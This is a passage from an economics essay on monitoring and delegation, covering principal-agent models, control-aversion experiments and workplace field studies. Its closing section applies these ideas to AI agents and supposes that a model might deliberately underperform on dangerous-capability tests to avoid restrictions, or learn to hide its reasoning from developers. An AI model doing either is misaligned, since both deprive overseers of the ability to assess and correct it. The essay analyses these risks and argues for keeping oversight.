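E × 1 + (1 − E) × e × 0.9

The last column of the table shows what the principal would get if it gave up the right to overrule the agent and offered its own project only when the agent had found nothing.

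| How often the principal is informed | Agent's chance of finding a project, if the principal can overrule it | Principal's payoff if it can overrule | Principal's payoff if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Half the time | 40% | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 90% of the time | 8% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A principal that is informed half the time does worse than one that is never informed. Its payoff would be 0.86 if the agent looked as hard as it does when the principal is never informed, but the agent looks less hard, which lowers the principal's payoff by 0.18. The payoff is lowest, at 0.65, when the principal is informed about 31 percent of the time. The principal has to be informed more than 61 percent of the time to do better than if it were never informed, and more often still once the cost of the information is included.

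The power to overrule causes the harm, since the same half-informed principal gets 0.82 without it. The principal gains here because an agent searches harder when it cannot be overruled, whereas Dessein's village gained from delegating because its contractor already knew the ground.

These results hold only when the principal and the agent want similar things. If the agent's favourite were worth only 0.5 to the principal, the principal would get 0.40 if never informed and 0.60 if informed half the time. With the other numbers unchanged, a little information hurts the principal only if the agent's favourite is worth more than 0.625 to the principal.

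A principal that keeps the right to overrule will be tempted to use it, so a promise not to interfere is hard to believe. Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that make it more credible. A supervisor with many subordinates has little time to study what each of them proposes, and an urgent decision leaves no time to investigate thoroughly. A superior who deals with the same people for years can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. They show that, in a sense, the best organisations always run overloaded. Overload can be useful when subordinates are looking for good ideas, but it was simply a weakness when staff had time to review only 200 of 585 alarms, because those staff were looking for bad actions.

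### Threats that a well-informed principal cannot keep

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that making it easier to learn about an agent's performance can also weaken incentives, because the principal finds it harder to commit to threats. In Aghion and Tirole's summary of the argument, an agent works partly to look able, and has less reason to work if the principal can measure ability more accurately.

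Suppose half of all contractors are able. An able contractor has a 90 percent chance of finishing a road on time if it works hard and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. The others have a 30 percent chance either way. A second contract is worth 50 to the contractor, hard work costs 10, and the village threatens to replace any contractor that finishes late.

If the village sees only the finishing date, it will carry out its threat to replace a late contractor, because a late contractor has a 12.5 percent chance of being able and a new one has a 50 percent chance. Hard work therefore raises an able contractor's chance of a second contract by 40 percentage points. That increase is worth 20 to the contractor, so the contractor works hard.

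Now suppose the village hires an engineer who can tell whether a contractor is able. When an able contractor finishes late, the village keeps it, because a replacement would probably do worse on the next road. Able contractors expect this and stop working hard, so the chance that the first road is on time falls from 60 to 40 percent. The village now chooses better contractors for the second road, but this raises the chance that that road is on time only from 43 to 45 percent, assuming that nobody works hard when no further contract is at stake.

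The village would do better to send the engineer home, or to sign a contract that ends automatically if the road is late. The same reasoning applies when a firm decides whether to make a part itself or buy it. The firm knows why its own workshop is behind, and some of the reasons will be good. It knows much less about an outside supplier's troubles, which makes it easier to drop the supplier.

Crémer's argument holds only if the principal cannot commit in advance, the agent fears replacement, and motivating the agent matters more than selecting a good one. If the contractors differed much more in ability than in effort, the engineer would be worth having.

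### Good results that raise the next target

Aghion and Tirole cite earlier work by Michael Riordan in which a well-informed principal can seize the gains from an agent's investments. The ratchet effect is a related danger. An agent that does well reveals how much it can do, and the principal then raises the target. An agent that foresees this hides its ability.

Suppose a worker earns 1 for each part made above a monthly target, and each part takes effort worth 0.4. The firm sets next month's target equal to this month's output. Making one more part this month earns the worker 1 now but raises next month's target by one, which reduces next month's pay by 1. The gain and loss in pay cancel, so the worker is 0.4 worse off because of the effort. If the firm raised the target by only half as much, the worker would gain 0.1 from the extra part, and if it fixed the target for both months, the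 worker would gain 0.6.

The sociologist Donald Roy saw this happen while working as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. He reports in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) that the company paid by the piece, but workers warned newcomers not to turn in more than about $1.25 worth of work an hour, because they expected the company to retime any job that paid better and cut its rate. On easy jobs they reached the limit early and idled for the rest of the shift.

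That evidence comes from one shop, whose workers may have misjudged the company. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval tested the effect in the laboratory in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011). Employers could learn about a worker's ability from early output and later use it to the worker's disadvantage. Many able workers hid their ability, but they almost stopped doing so when there was competition in the labour market, whether it favoured workers or employers. Workers who can leave have less to fear from a higher target, and workers who can be replaced take a risk by looking mediocre. The ratchet effect should therefore be most serious where neither side can easily switch, as may be the case for a government department and its only supplier.

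More monitoring does not solve this problem if it improves the principal's estimate of what the agent could do. The principal has to limit how it uses that estimate, for example by fixing piece rates for several years.

### Do people resent control?

Like Prat's fund managers, who conform to protect their reputations, these agents respond to what the principal will do with the information. They don't mind being watched in itself. People may also dislike control itself.

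Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, looked for this reaction in a simple game. The agent starts with 120 points and can give any number of them to the principal, who receives double. Before the agent decides, the principal may impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so the principal should always gain by imposing it.

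Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 10, the average gift was 17.5 points, compared with 23 when the principal set none. A minimum of 5 reduced gifts even more, while a minimum of 20 made little difference on average. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

Whether control helps the principal in this game depends on the mix of agents. If four in ten would give nothing and six would give 30, the average is 18. A minimum of 10 makes the selfish four give 10. A fairly small difference in how much the generous six resent the minimum can then reverse the result. If they cut their gifts to 20, the average falls to 16, but if they cut them only to 25, it rises to 19.

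Later experiments found less resentment. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the game four times with 476 students, using the two lower minimums. They largely confirmed that some people give less under control, but the loss was usually too small to take away much of the minimum's benefit.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants the original study's questionnaire, which asked how motivated people would be in imaginary workplaces. The answers were much like those of the original participants, even though behaviour in the game had been different. To find out why, they ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. The hidden costs of control then clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to react more strongly to control when generosity and spite cost them nothing, so an employer that asks staff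 how they would respond to monitoring may overestimate how badly they would react.

How much people resent monitoring also depends on their experience, so a level that offends one workforce may seem normal to another. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, had 721 working Germans play a repeated version of the game online. Without control, East and West Germans put in similar effort. Under control, West Germans were more likely to reduce their effort, but the difference was significant only among people born before 1980, who had known the two political systems. Those who had moved between the two parts of the country reacted like people from the part they had left.

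Participants in Falk and Kosfeld's game met only once, whereas employers and staff usually have time to learn about each other. In *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?*, Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2021) paired 176 students for 15 rounds in a game where both did best if both worked hard, but each could gain by slacking. The second player could look at the first player's choice before making their own. In some sessions, the first player found out afterwards whether the second had looked.

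Players chose high effort 72 percent of the time when checks were visible and 58 percent when they were hidden, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. If being checked had offended them, they should have cooperated less when they knew about it. Drouvelis and colleagues explain that visible checks are reassuring because a partner who looks probably intends to match the other's effort. Their data give this explanation little support, because the gap was at least as large in sessions where a computer decided whether to look (19 percentage points, against 12 when partners decided), even though looking then revealed nothing about the partner. The experiment is better evidence that visible checks did not cause much resentment than that they built trust.

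### Removing monitoring at work

In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied an enormous mobile phone factory in China whose managers could see the whole floor. Students working undercover on the production lines learned that workers had found faster ways to do their jobs but returned to the official method when a manager came near. Bernstein then had curtains hung around a few randomly chosen lines, and output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 percent.

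The managers could no longer see what the workers did, but they still received figures on output and defects. That suited a job in which results were easy to count and workers knew some things about the method that managers didn't. The case also shows how an incentive problem can look like resentment. A worker caught using an unofficial method risks a reprimand and may get little credit for the extra phones. With so few curtained lines, though, some of the gain could have come from luck or from the workers' interest in the experiment.

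Monitors can cause losses themselves. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, studied 600 officers who buy supplies for government offices in Punjab, Pakistan. Auditors had to approve purchases before the government would pay. In a randomly chosen group of offices, the researchers shifted some authority from the auditors to the purchasing officers. Prices fell by 9 percent, with no loss of quality.

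The gain was larger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses for good purchasing, tested separately, had little effect except where the auditor was prompt. An officer cannot bargain well if suppliers expect to wait months for their money. The experiment therefore shows a benefit from removing bad monitoring, and gives no reason to expect the same gain where auditors are quick and officers are corrupt. In Olken's study of Indonesian road projects, builders stole less when an audit was certain, but those auditors could not delay deliveries of materials.

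*Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing resentment. The experiment took place at a German bakery chain with 145 shops, where staff had to record things like when they took bread out of the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. The chain asked staff which checklists took the most time for the least benefit, then removed two of them from a random half of its shops. Sales rose by 2.7 percent, and far fewer shop managers left. Waste and theft did not increase, and undercover shoppers gave similar scores.

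Sales rose about as much in quiet hours as in busy ones, so saved time does not seem to be the reason for the increase. Surveys found that staff in these shops had become more trusting and committed. But staff without vocational training became more likely to leave, perhaps because the checklists had helped them do the job.

Before the experiment, the chain's regional managers predicted which shops would benefit. Sales rose by 5 percent in those shops and did not change in the others. This is useful evidence because the average effect is fairly uncertain, and a chance increase would be no more likely in the shops the managers had picked than in the others. Afterwards the chain abolished one checklist everywhere and brought back the other, which helped staff coordinate their work.

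Friebel and colleagues express the gain from removing a checklist as

c + θ − m × p × k

where c is the time and money the checklist takes, θ is the harm it does through resentment, p is the chance of a problem, k is what the problem would cost, and m is the chance that the checklist catches and solves it. Suppose a checklist costs 3 a day in staff time and 2 in lost goodwill. Problems worth 40 occur on one day in five, and the checklist solves half of them, which saves 4 a day. The shop gains 1 a day by dropping it. If problems occurred on two days in five, the shop would lose 3 by doing so.

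Adding monitoring can have mixed results even within one firm. In *Money or Monitoring*, Cai, Luo and Wang (2025) ran an experiment at a Chinese electric car maker where about a quarter of new workers left within ten days. Plant staff already visited each work station about 11 times a week. The researchers added one weekly visit for six weeks at a randomly chosen 40 percent of 79 stations. At each added visit, a monitor rated every worker on a form.

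Team managers' scores for these workers rose by 3.1 points, from an average of about 81 out of 100, mainly for quality and safety. The workers did not put in longer hours, and were about 12 percent less likely to be at the firm at the end of the year. Those who left were not clearly worse workers than those who stayed, so losing them did not benefit the firm. After counting the cost of recruiting and training replacements, Cai and colleagues found that the extra visits cost the firm more than it gained from them.

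The finding on departures is firmer because it comes from employment records. The team managers who gave the scores also counted the visits for the researchers. They could therefore tell which stations got more visits, and may have scored them more generously. Small bonuses from other plant staff also rose, by about 23 yuan a month, but those staff reward good work they notice, and extra visits give them more chances to notice it.

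In the same firm, a one-off bonus of 1,600 yuan, nearly half a month's pay, had almost the opposite effects to the visits. Workers who received it stayed longer and worked at least 16 more hours a month, but their scores did not improve. A firm that loses many new workers might therefore gain more from the bonus, while a firm for which quality is critical, such as a brake maker, might still prefer the visits.

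Workers who doubt that anyone checks their work may respond better to monitoring than the bakery staff, who already had to record their smiles. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) made the monitors of remote workers in Kenya more visible without changing pay or the monitoring technology. The workers improved at parts of the job for which they were not directly paid.

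### Which arguments apply to AI agents

Resentment is the weakest reason to watch an AI agent less. In the bakery example, dropping the checklist produces a gain of 1, but it would produce a loss of 1 if θ were zero. A software check may also cost much less than 3. A model trained on human writing might imitate an offended worker, but a developer can test for that by having the model play Falk and Kosfeld's game with and without the minimum.

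Aghion and Tirole's argument requires an agent that gains when the principal adopts its proposal and loses something when it searches, but the agent need not have feelings. Training could create both incentives, for example if a developer rewards a model for accepted proposals and penalises it for using computing time. Models differ in how closely they follow such incentives, as Malenfant's text game showed. To test whether expecting to be overruled changes how much an agent searches, a company could tell it, in a random half of tasks, that a reviewer will probably replace its proposal, then compare how many options it examines in each half.

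Even if the agent searches less, giving up the right to overrule it may be a poor remedy. Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's favourite project never harms the principal. If one project in ten did 5 units of harm and the rest were worth 0.9 each, the agent's proposals would be worth an average of 0.31 to the principal. A little information starts to hurt the principal only when that average reaches 0.625, so this principal should watch more.

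Crémer's argument applies to an AI agent only if the prospect of being replaced affects what the agent does. It applies more readily to the company that supplies the model. A customer whose engineers talk to the supplier every day will hear a plausible reason for each failure, and may keep renewing a contract it had threatened to end. The customer could instead write the required success rate into the contract, with an automatic refund if the model falls short.

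The ratchet effect arises only if the agent cares about more than the present task. A model that starts every job afresh, with no stake in later ones, has no reason to hide its ability, even if doing well would raise its future targets. But a model with aims of its own might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities if it expected a good score to bring tighter restrictions. A firm that pays piece rates can remove a worker's reason to hide ability by promising not to raise the worker's target. That remedy fails here because the test would be useless to a developer that promised not to act on the result.

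Bernstein's workers hid their methods from observers who might punish them, and a model can learn to do the same if training penalises what it writes in its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the developer would be the wrong solution, because the developer needs it to find misconduct. The developer can instead keep reading the reasoning but leave it out of the training rewards.

The finding from Pakistan carries over most directly, because the monitors caused the losses and would have done so whatever the purchasing officers were like. Suppose the factory's agent places 200 orders a month, and waiting a day for the buyer's approval costs 300 rupees an order in idle machines. Requiring approval for every order then costs 60,000 rupees a month. If a repeat of the forty overpriced orders, which cost 333,000 rupees, would otherwise happen once in ten months, approval saves only about 33,000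 rupees a month. The factory should require approval only for orders priced more than a few percent above the market. If that holds up one order in twenty, the delays cost 3,000 rupees a month, and the buyer still sees every order that is 20 percent too expensive.
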